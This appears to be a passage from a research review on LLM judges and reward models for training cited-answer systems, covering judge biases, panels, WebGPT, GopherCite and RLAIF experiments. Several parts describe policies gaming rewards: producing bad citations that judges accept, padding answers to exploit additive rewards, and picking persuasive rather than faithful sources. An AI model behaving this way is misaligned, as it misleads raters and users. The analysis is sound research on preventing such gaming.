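| Judge | F1 | Good citations rejected, of 115 | Bad citations accepted, of 509 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 21 | 71 |
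| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 54 | 12 |

Youden's index, the pass rate for good citations minus the pass rate for bad ones, is 0.68 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.51 for GPT-OSS. GPT-5.4-mini would therefore give a policy a stronger incentive to make supported claims on average. But it accepts about six times as many bad citations as GPT-OSS, and a policy can learn to produce the kinds of bad citations that a judge accepts. GPT-OSS would leave nearly half of the good citations unrewarded, which could teach a policy to cite less or hedge more.

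Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem on support is that judges reject good citations, since they caught 86% to nearly 100% of planted errors, depending on the type. That may be too reassuring, because these detection rates don't cover failures that weren't planted. About 60% of the claims had planted errors, yet 81.6% of the pairs failed on support, so roughly a fifth of the pairs probably failed without any tampering. Those failures are closer to what a policy would produce.

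The rankings also changed on the disputed decisions. GPT-5.4-mini had one of the lowest F1 scores for support on the full set, but the highest (0.78) on the disputed cases. Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked first for support on the full set, scored 0.67 on the disputed cases. On relevance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 0.70 to 0.42. F1 depends on how many items deserve to pass, so the order of the judges is more informative here than the size of each change. Only 115 of the disputed decisions concerned support.

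### Choosing a cheaper judge

The most expensive of the eight judges cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest:

| Judge | Relative cost | Relevance: F1 | Relevance: kappa | Support: F1 | Support: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
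| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

GPT-5-mini scored highest on relevance and cost about 1/23 as much as Opus. The two most expensive judges scored highest on support, but the uncertainty ranges of all eight judges overlapped. Because the judges graded the same citations, comparing their verdicts directly might still show that some are better than others.

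The F1 scores for relevance overstate how well the judges did. Since 79.3% of the sources were relevant, a judge that accepted every source without reading it would have an F1 of 0.885, higher than six of the eight, but a kappa of zero. All eight were stricter than the final labels, possibly in part because the prompt's relevance question was whether a source "provides supporting information", which overlaps with the separate question about support.

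These results make a cheap judge a reasonable candidate for checking citations, but they come from a single document, and two of the judges (GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6) had also helped propose the labels. A developer would still need to test candidates on their own material, separately for each criterion, and count both kinds of error. A cheap judge can do well on one task and much worse on others. *MuninAI* (2026) used a support checker with under a billion parameters that had an AUC of 0.95 on question answering but only 0.71 and 0.72 on two other tasks from the same dataset.

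Cheap judges can also be either too strict or too lenient. GPT-OSS, the cheapest judge above, rejected the most good citations. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small study of questions that the sources only partly answer, the cheaper judge was more lenient and missed many unsupported additions. Across 30 questions, it scored one answering model 0.10 higher than another. With a stronger judge, the difference was −0.02, too small to tell the two models apart.

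### Grounding and abstention in law

Legal questions are a hard test because a fluent answer may rest on the wrong provision, and a general reader won't notice. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They paired each question with six sets of passages. Three sets contained the supporting passage and nine distractors, and three contained only distractors. Four language models answered every version, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled the answers.

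The benchmark preferred abstaining to answering when the supporting passage was missing. When the passage was present, it ranked responses first by whether they attempted an answer, then by faithfulness, legal correctness and completeness. Legal correctness needs a separate check because an answer can follow the retrieved passages and still reach the wrong legal conclusion. These rules produced 1,220 pairs of responses. With labels from other language models, the preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and switched in 1.2%, but no legal expert checked the labels.

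Franzone and colleagues then trained models on such pairs with DPO and scored each answer by the probability the model gave its text. Ministral-8B started at 59.3% on the legal benchmark, where guessing gives 50%. Training on the legal pairs raised its score to only 61.9%, while training on ContextualJudgeBench's general pairs raised it to 67.6%. Abstentions are much shorter than answers, and a text's total probability falls with every added token, so length can outweigh the difference in grounding. After the researchers rewrote refusals and faulty answers to match the length of good ones, training on both sets of pairs raised the score to 84.9%. Some of that gain may come from learning to recognise the rewritten refusals, since the paper's description of its scoring suggests that the test contained them too.

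Tests on American law do not have that problem. On yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, the untrained model almost always chose "yes" and scored 54.2%. After training, it scored 70.4% and got most questions right both when the correct answer was "yes" and when it was "no". On bar exam questions, which require more legal reasoning, its score rose only from 56.4% to 60.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

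## What human raters and LLM judges wrongly favour

Benchmarks measure how often a judge picks the wrong answer. For training, the features that wrongly chosen answers share also matter, because a policy can learn to produce more of those features. Researchers look for them by fitting a statistical model to thousands of choices, or by changing one feature of an answer and checking whether the verdict changes. Only the second method can establish that the feature caused the verdict.

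### What users reward in cited answers

Search Arena is a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and can vote for the one they prefer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, describe 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, which they collected over seven weeks from 11,650 people in 136 countries. To see which features went with winning, they added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

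$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B) + \beta x)}}$$

Here $r$ is the overall strength of each system, $x$ is how much more of a feature (such as length) answer A has than answer B, on a standardised scale, and $\beta$ is the fitted coefficient. If one unit of $x$ is one standard deviation, as is usual, the coefficients translate into these chances of winning for a system with an equally strong opponent:

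| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.273 | 57% |

The last two rows come from a subset of about 780 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the web page it cited. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. This pattern would be expected if users noticed citations but seldom opened them.

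The analysis is correlational, so other explanations are possible. Longer answers tend to contain more claims of every kind, and they may also be more complete. Readers might still find some of the "irrelevant" citations useful, such as those where the claim went slightly beyond the cited page or the source was loosely related. The preference for length was also weaker for simple factual lookups, with a coefficient of 0.156, less than half the overall figure.

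Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons again. The experts agreed with the users on 68% of the votes that were not ties, where guessing would give 50%. Miroyan and colleagues argue that only the person who typed a question knows what they wanted, so a vote shows which answer suited that person, not which was objectively correct. This argument is reasonable for longer answers, since some users want detail. It is weaker for citations, because whether a page supports a claim doesn't depend on what the user wanted.

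### People and LLM judges on the same answers

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compares the preferences of people and four open-weight LLM judges on the same pairs of cited answers to scientific questions. The human preferences come from SciArena, which has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA, which has 169 by PhD-level annotators. The people could open the cited sources, but the LLM judges saw only the answers.

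The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when one feature is one standard deviation higher and the other measured features stay the same. Diversity is highest when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources.

| Feature | SciArena: people | SciArena: judges | ResearchQA: people | ResearchQA: judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 | +11.7 | +7.8 and +8.8 for two, unclear for two |
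| Number of citations | −3.5 | −12.8 and −2.1 for two, unclear for two | −6.5 | No clear effect |
| Length | No clear effect | Longer preferred by three of four | +21.4 | +5.9 to +11.2 for three of four |
| Citations missing from the reference list, or the reverse | Not measured | Not measured | −10.1 | No clear effect |

Both groups of academics preferred fewer citations, whereas Search Arena's users preferred more. The academics and users differ in expertise, and Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, which the Search Arena analysis did not. A reward model could push a policy to add or remove citations, depending on whose choices it was fitted to.

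The three general-purpose judges preferred longer answers in both datasets. Comparing them with human raters would reveal this bias on SciArena, where the researchers had no clear preference about length. On ResearchQA, people also preferred longer answers, so the same comparison would treat the judges' preference as agreement. Only two models wrote the ResearchQA answers, so some of the apparent preference for length there may be a preference for one model. The fourth judge, Skywork-Critic, showed no length bias in either dataset, perhaps because its developers trained it specifically to judge.

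Measuring a judge's bias relative to people also hides any bias they share. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judges in several languages, GPT-4o mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Qwen2.5 7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. A judge that scored zero on this scale would still have whatever length bias people have.

Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment on ResearchQA in which they damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair and left the text of both answers unchanged. Scrambling the words in the titles, or replacing publication years with wrong ones, lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Attaching the links to the wrong titles lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was statistically clear for just two judges, even though wrong links would do the most to stop a reader from checking a claim. Wrong past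 years also lowered preference more than impossible future years did. The judges evidently reacted to the reference list, but not in proportion to how serious the faults were.

### Correcting for length

The simplest correction for length bias is to tell the judge to ignore length. When Hou and colleagues added this instruction to the prompt, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same, so the instruction evidently does not remove a length bias large enough to measure.

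A statistical correction works better for ranking systems. Miroyan and colleagues controlled for length, number of citations and type of source together to estimate how strong each system would be if all answers were alike in these respects. The systems' scores moved closer together, and the gaps between the three best systems from the search company Perplexity shrank markedly, because much of their apparent difference in quality was associated with length and citations.

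This correction removes the average reward for length, including any part that long answers deserved. If longer answers cover more of the question, the corrected score will undervalue coverage. A single correction also cannot fit every question, since length mattered less than half as much for factual lookups. A training penalty based on the overall figure would be too large for long lookups and too small for long analyses.

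It also leaves in place every feature that nobody measured. *CARE* (2026), a paper on combining judges' scores, cites earlier work in which judges overrated answers with citations, numbers or a confident tone, even when these were irrelevant to the question.

### The order of the answers

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, researchers show the judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and count how often the winner changes. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight judges from four model families this way in *Who Judges Matters*. The winner changed in 55.4% of pairs, and the judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time.

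Randomness alone cannot produce a figure above 50%. Suppose a judge has a real preference between two answers but picks the preferred one only with probability $p$ each time. The chance that its two verdicts name different winners is

$$2p(1-p) \le 0.5$$

A judge with no position bias changes its winner in at most half of pairs when the answers are swapped, and it reaches that limit if it picks at random. If the judge ignores the answers and picks the first one with probability $q$, the chance that its winner changes is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which rises towards 1 as $q$ does. Gemma 2 changed its winner in 78.8% of pairs, which would fit a judge that picked the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content. Qwen 2.5 changed its winner in 42.1%, which could be due to randomness or mild position bias.

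Newer judges vary as much. On summaries, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that the winner changed in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges comparing English answers in both orders chose whichever answer came first both times in 18.9% of pairs, and whichever came second both times in 2.2%.

The usual correction for position bias is to run the judge on both orders of a pair and record a tie if the winner changes. A preference based only on position then favours neither answer. But the tie also discards any information the judgments contained about the answers, so the pair provides no training signal for the policy. With Awuni and colleagues' judges, more than half of all pairs would become ties, and judging would take twice as many model calls.

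Adding up the judge's probabilities across both answer orders keeps more information than using only its two verdicts. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 30% chance when A comes second. The verdicts conflict, so the result is a tie under the usual rule. Adding the probabilities gives A 1.2 and B 0.8, so A wins.

Order may also affect human raters. Search Arena shows each answer on the left or right at random, so position doesn't favour any system on average, but it can still affect individual votes.

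### A judge's own text and its relatives'

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own text. Family preference is the same tendency for text from related models. Both are easy to mistake for good judgement, because a strong model's answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them.

Awuni and colleagues' figures show how large this mistake can be. Each number below is the average share of a comparison that a judge awarded to answers from a family, with a tie counting as half:

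| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Judges from the other families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

LLM judges from all four model families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and human labels of which answer was better did not explain the advantage. This bias was measured by comparing different judges on the same answers, which removes the effect of answer quality. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased. Comparing each judge's ratings of different families' answers gives a misleading result, because the Qwen judge rated Qwen's answers 0.160 above everyone else's, while the Yi judge rated Yi's 0.004 below. That difference is mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses the same principle for medical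 answers, comparing the rank that a model gives its own answer with the rank that other models give it.

Evidence that recent LLM judges favour their own text is mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own text 0.86 points higher than other models' text, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for other differences.

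LLM judges favour their own answers less when they mark each answer against a rubric of yes-or-no criteria than when they choose between two answers, but some bias remains. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that software can verify, so they knew which verdicts were wrong. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time when judging whether programs would pass particular tests, but it wrongly passed its own failing programs about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges. Some other models judged their own text more harshly than other models' text.

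The programming result need not mean that GPT-5 recognised its own work. A model that misunderstands a task may write a faulty program and then approve it for the same reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference only as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own bad answer than a similarly bad answer from another model. The explanation matters less for training, because a judge will tend to miss the mistakes that the policy tends to make if both are versions of one model.

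If a judge gives a fixed bonus to text from related models, the bonus cancels out during GRPO because one policy wrote every answer in the group. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) relies on this when it has GPT-5.1 compare two answers that GPT-5.1 also wrote. The bonus doesn't fully cancel if it depends on wording. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token of text from related models about twice the probability they gave tokens of other text, and that predictable text tended to win. Accounting for predictability shrank the estimated family effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability caused the effect. Some of a policy's answers will be more predictable to the judge than others, so training could still move the policy towards the judge's phrasing.

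A related problem is preference leakage, in which a judge favours a model trained on data that the judge or a related model produced. A policy first trained on GPT-written examples and then rewarded by a GPT judge already shares some of the judge's phrasing when the reward training begins. Human raters can help check for this bias because they have no reason to find one model family's phrasing more familiar, though the check is weaker if they use the same AI systems every day.

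### Prompts, scores and comparisons

An LLM judge can change its verdict on the same answers when only the wording or format of the prompt changes. When Hou and colleagues asked their judges to reason step by step before choosing, up to 16% of the verdicts changed. The reward therefore depends partly on how the prompt is written.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judge as A Judge*, try to train this sensitivity away with a method called ConsJudge, designed for retrieval-based answers:

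1. The judge picks the best and worst of several answers under eight prompts, which combine four criteria in different ways: made-up content, completeness, coherence and agreement in meaning with a reference answer.
2. Software measures how similar each written judgment is to the other seven.
3. DPO trains the judge to prefer its most typical judgment to its least typical one.

Liu and colleagues then used judges to choose training pairs for answer systems. An 8-billion-parameter system averaged 65.7 across six datasets when ConsJudge chose the pairs and 63.6 when the untrained judge did. A smaller system gained less than one point. Most of the datasets are scored by comparing answers with a reference, so the gain does not depend only on another model's opinion. But ConsJudge was also given the reference answers. Without them, the accuracy of one version's selected answers fell from 52.3%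 to 41.1%. ConsJudge could therefore lose much of its advantage on open-ended questions with no reference.

Consistency training also keeps any bias the judge shows under all eight prompts. If the judge favours long answers under every prompt, its most typical judgment will favour them too. The small judges in Tiwari's study repeated their scores almost perfectly but matched people's judgments poorly, so a judge can be consistent without being accurate.

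Judges can also contradict themselves between formats. A judge may give answer A 4 out of 5 and answer B 3, then choose B when comparing them directly. It may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no ranking to train on. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured both problems. The first pair of columns gives the share of answer pairs where scores and comparisons conflicted, and the second pair gives the share of five-answer sets that contained a contradictory set of preferences:

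| Judge | Score conflicts, usual method | Score conflicts, TrustJudge | Contradictory sets, usual method | Contradictory sets, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37% | 29% | 55% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 23% | 24% | 6% |

Many of these conflicts involve ties. A five-point scale gives answers of different quality the same score, and the usual comparison method records a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changes the winner. TrustJudge replaces the judge's single score with the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both would normally get 4, but their averages are 4.4 and 3.6. For comparisons, one version of TrustJudge adds the probabilities from both orders.

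Finer scores help only if the differences between them reflect quality. When Wang and colleagues used TrustJudge to choose training pairs for an 8-billion-parameter chat model, the model's win rate was 24.2%, compared with 20.9% when they used ordinary five-point scores. After adjustment for length, the win rates were 20.5% and 19.1%, so more than half of the gain was associated with longer answers. GPT-4o was the judge in both cases.

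### Panels of judges

If judges make different mistakes, a vote among them should cancel many of the errors. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. The models' main task was to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles checking a citation. Kohli treated the majority choice of 100 people as the correct label.

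The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is roughly

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

where $\phi$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel had lost through shared errors.

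Panels of judges from different model families help with errors specific to one family. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and accuracy did not fall. The choice of judges matters. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge on a panel was related to a model that wrote one of the two answers, the panel gave a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. A panel is also a safeguard for developers who don't know which judge is best, but it does not correct a preference for length or citations that most of its members share.

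Judges on a panel often disagree because they weigh qualities differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges choose between answers and separately compare them on 87 qualities, such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the separate comparisons, counting only those where each judge gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped. One judge might prefer the more specific answer and another the more insightful one, even though both agree which is which. The result of a simple vote then depends on which models are on the panel.

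Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons on separate criteria and fitted new weights for those criteria to a sample of the labels they wanted to match. Average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Reweighting corrects a judge that gives too much weight to detail, but not one that gets the facts wrong. When judges chose different overall winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. Reweighting also copies any bias in the labels, so weights fitted to Search Arena's votes would probably reward length.

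### Showing the rater the evidence

Preferences that human raters and LLM judges share need to be checked against something other than either's general impression. For citations, this means showing the rater the cited passage. Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges access to the sources and giving people reading tools that highlight the relevant passage, but they tested neither. The RAGferee reward model did much worse when trained without the documents, which suggests that access to them can help a great deal.

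A rater who can see the cited passage can avoid rewarding an irrelevant citation, but only by reading the passage carefully and applying a sensible standard. TREC's assessors sometimes misread the passages they were given, and GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors when given the same passages. Two models given the same evidence can also rank answers differently. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored how faithful 80 retrieval-based answers were to their sources. Their average scores were almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.86, but Kendall's tau between their scores was only 0.38.

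Raters who check citations can still prefer longer answers. To remove this preference, they need a list of essential facts, or nuggets, which can show that a short answer contains the same ones as a long answer.

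## Training experiments with human ratings and with model ratings in their place

OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite, two early answer systems, were trained on comparisons of whole answers by people who could read the supporting passages. Later experiments changed what the raters evaluated, replaced the raters with a language model, or divided the rating between people and models.

### WebGPT and the best of 64 answers

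*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. At each step the model receives the question, part of the current page and a list of its past actions. It replies with one command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Software saves each quoted passage with its page title. When browsing ends, the model writes an answer from the saved passages.

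People first used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, and the model learned to imitate them. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers, nearly all to questions from "Explain Like I'm Five". They were told to rate how trustworthy the sources were, mark how well the sources supported each claim, and then choose the better answer. They did not have to check whether claims were true, because that would have been difficult and subjective. Each comparison still took about 10 minutes, or roughly 3,600 hours in all. Two raters agreed 73% of the time, with half an agreement counted when one chose a tie and the other preferred an answer.

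Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the final choices. They also tried training it to predict some of the detailed marks, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, those marks were optional in 90% of comparisons, so there may have been too few to learn from.

The researchers used the reward model for reinforcement learning with PPO and for best-of-64 selection, in which the imitation model browses and answers 64 times and the reward model picks one answer. Compared with the imitation model's answers, raters preferred the reinforcement-learning model's 58% of the time and the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time. These are leads of 0.32 and 0.75 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Combining the two methods added little to selection alone.

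Selection has the advantage of hindsight. Searching the web is unpredictable, and a system that makes 64 attempts can visit many more pages and keep the answer that turned out best. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers by imitation models and from selected answers, so it was probably less reliable on what reinforcement learning produced. The distances involved fit that explanation. Picking the best of $n$ answers changes the answer probabilities by a KL divergence of at most

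$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 3.2 for 64 answers. The reinforcement-learning run had reached about 12 when the researchers stopped it, so it moved nearly four times as far from the imitation model for less than half the gain. Its advantage is cost in use, since it needs one attempt per question instead of 64.

Raters preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers in 56% of comparisons, and to the top-voted Reddit answers in 69%. The 56% figure is more informative because demonstrators and raters worked from similar instructions and both sets of answers came with sources. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed WebGPT's citations and hired new raters with minimal instructions, who had a harder time checking facts.

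Nakano and colleagues warn that training on human ratings rewards a model for choosing sources that raters will find convincing, even if those sources don't fairly reflect the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted a question's assumptions. If asked how jellyfish function without nervous systems, a model trained this way could find a page that also wrongly says jellyfish have none, and quote it accurately.

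### GopherCite and the evidence raters saw

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers with a claim and a quotation from one web page. Software searches Google with the user's question, gives the model long extracts from the results, and restricts its output so that a quotation must match the source exactly.

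Raters saw two answers with their quotations. They marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to show the whole answer was true, then chose the answer they preferred. The researchers kept only raters whose preferences matched theirs on at least 85% of a test set, and collected 33,242 rated pairs.

The reward model received the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the page, so that it had the same information as the raters. If a quotation did not support an answer but the next paragraph of the page did, raters would mark the answer unsupported. A reward model that also received that paragraph would have to learn to ignore it, and might instead learn to score answers highly despite poorly chosen quotations. However, without the rest of the page, neither the raters nor the reward model can detect when the surrounding text changes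 what a quotation means.

The table shows how often raters judged an answer both plausible and supported, on 115 short factual questions and 121 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five". The supervised model was trained only on answers that raters approved.

| Method | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61% | 46% |
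| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (factual) or 16 (explanations) | 75% | 67% |

Human-written answers to the factual questions, with human-selected evidence, scored 84%. As with WebGPT, choosing among many answers helped more than reinforcement learning. The order of the bottom two rows is less certain, because each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points. On explanations, the reinforcement-learning model's share of plausible answers fell as the number of candidates grew. Overoptimisation would produce that pattern, since a larger pool makes the reward model more likely to select an answer it scores too highly.

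The reward model's scores also helped the system decide when not to answer. When it replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of good answers among the rest rose above 90% for factual questions and above 80% for explanations.

A supported answer can still be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Such errors are hard to avoid when answers must include a supporting quote. If no page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, the model cannot quote support for the true answer, but it can quote a source for the false one that a rater could find barely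 acceptable.

### Marking errors instead of choosing a winner

Both systems recorded a rater's judgment of a long answer as a single preference. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, instead asked raters to mark the errors in each answer. The policy, a small model (T5-large), was given relevant passages with each question, so the experiment covers learning to write from sources but not learning to find them.

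Raters marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, facts that were wrong or that the passages did not support, and missing information. The researchers fitted a separate reward model to each kind. One scores every clause for relevance, one scores every sentence for accuracy, and one scores the whole answer for completeness. Leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the total reward is

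$$0.3 \sum_{\text{clauses}} (\pm 1) + 0.5 \sum_{\text{sentences}} (\pm 1) + 0.3\,c$$

where each +1 means no error, each −1 means an error, and $c$ is the completeness score. Take an answer of two sentences with two clauses each, in which one clause is off topic and one sentence is unsupported. It earns 0.3 × (3 − 1) + 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0.6, plus 0.3$c$. The training algorithm applies each clause or sentence reward at the end of the text that earned it, so it can penalise the unsupported sentence without penalising the good one equally. Rubric rewards also split up the verdict, but by criterion and usually not by position in the answer.

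For comparison, the same raters also gave preferences between whole answers, and the researchers trained another policy on those. Each kind of rating took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. Raters agreed more often when marking errors, and reward models were easier to fit to those marks. The completeness model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs, while the overall preference model picked the preferred answer in only 57.2%, not far above chance.

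Evaluators then compared the two trained policies on 200 questions. They rated the policy trained on marked errors better overall on 61 questions, worse on 49 and equal on 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for completeness, where they rated that policy better on 39 questions and worse on 19. It also made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text, whereas the policy trained on preferences wrote more irrelevant text than the initial model.

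The policy can also exploit rewards for separate parts, because they are added together. A correct sentence with one off-topic clause still gets a reward of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so some padding raises the total reward. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 words or tokens, and the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. When they removed the accuracy reward, it wrote short, direct answers that were often made up. The balance between these behaviours depends on the weights the developers choose.

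### Replacing the human labels

The most direct test of replacing human raters with a model changes who labels the pairs and keeps the rest of the training setup as similar as possible. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran this test with Google's PaLM 2 models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took existing collections of human preferences and had a large PaLM 2 model label the same kinds of pairs, averaging its probabilities over both orders of each pair. They then fitted one reward model to the human labels and another to the machine labels, and trained a small policy against each.

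Human evaluators compared the resulting policies with each other and with a supervised baseline trained without reinforcement learning. The adjusted columns show the estimated result if both answers had been the same length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
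| Machine labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Human and machine labels worked about equally well. But more than half of the apparent improvement in summaries was associated with length, since both trained policies wrote summaries of about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, the policy trained on machine labels did better. Its replies were judged harmless 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels.

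This parity is surprising because the reward model fitted to human labels was better at predicting which existing answers people preferred. On new human choices between summaries, it was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the model fitted to machine labels. For helpful dialogue the gap was wider, at 76.0% to 67.8%. In a smaller experiment, labels from a detailed prompt produced a reward model with 74.2% accuracy, and labels from a basic prompt produced one with 77.9%. Evaluators preferred the policy trained with the detailed-prompt reward model in 59% of comparisons, although that reward model was less accurate. The detailed prompt's labels had matched people's choices slightly more often than the basic prompt's (78.0% to 76.1%), so something was lost or distorted when the researchers fitted the reward models.

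Skipping the reward model can avoid that loss. In one experiment, a small PaLM 2 model graded each new summary directly during training. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries in 60% of comparisons with those from a policy trained using a reward model fitted to the judgments of a same-size model, or 56% after adjustment for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct grading also helps because a reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes.

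The human-label arm also relied partly on machine judgement. For every policy, the researchers chose which version from the training run to evaluate by using a language model's comparisons and inspecting about a dozen examples themselves. This could have made the policies more alike.

None of the three tasks involved retrieval. Summarizing a Reddit post is the closest to writing a cited answer, because the evaluator can compare the summary with its source. But that source is one short post that is always relevant, while a rater of cited answers may have to read several long pages and decide whether they support each claim. GPT-4o judged support more leniently than TREC's assessors did. The parity on summaries therefore doesn't show that model ratings would work as well as human ratings for training answer systems.

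WebGPT and GopherCite were trained on human preferences, but neither experiment included a run with model preferences. Wu and colleagues left it to later work to test whether GPT-4's error labels could replace their human ones. It is unclear whether anyone has since replaced human ratings with model ratings in an otherwise identical experiment on a full answer system. Such a test would need the same pairs of answers, the same sources shown to both kinds of rater, and human evaluators who open the citations.

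The cost difference would also change for cited answers. Lee and colleagues estimated that a machine label cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices and a human label cost $0.67. They based the human figure on a per-word rate for reading 304 words. A WebGPT comparison took 10 minutes, so paying $0.67 for each would come to about $4 an hour. Careful human labels on cited answers therefore cost far more. A machine label would also cost more, because the judge would have to process the sources.

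### Choosing which pairs people label

If machine labels are good enough for most pairs, developers can reserve human raters for the rest. Simply pooling human and machine labels did not help in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on both to the baseline in 71% of comparisons, and the policy trained on human labels alone in 74%, a difference within the margin of error. More recent methods try to find the pairs where a human label will make the most difference.

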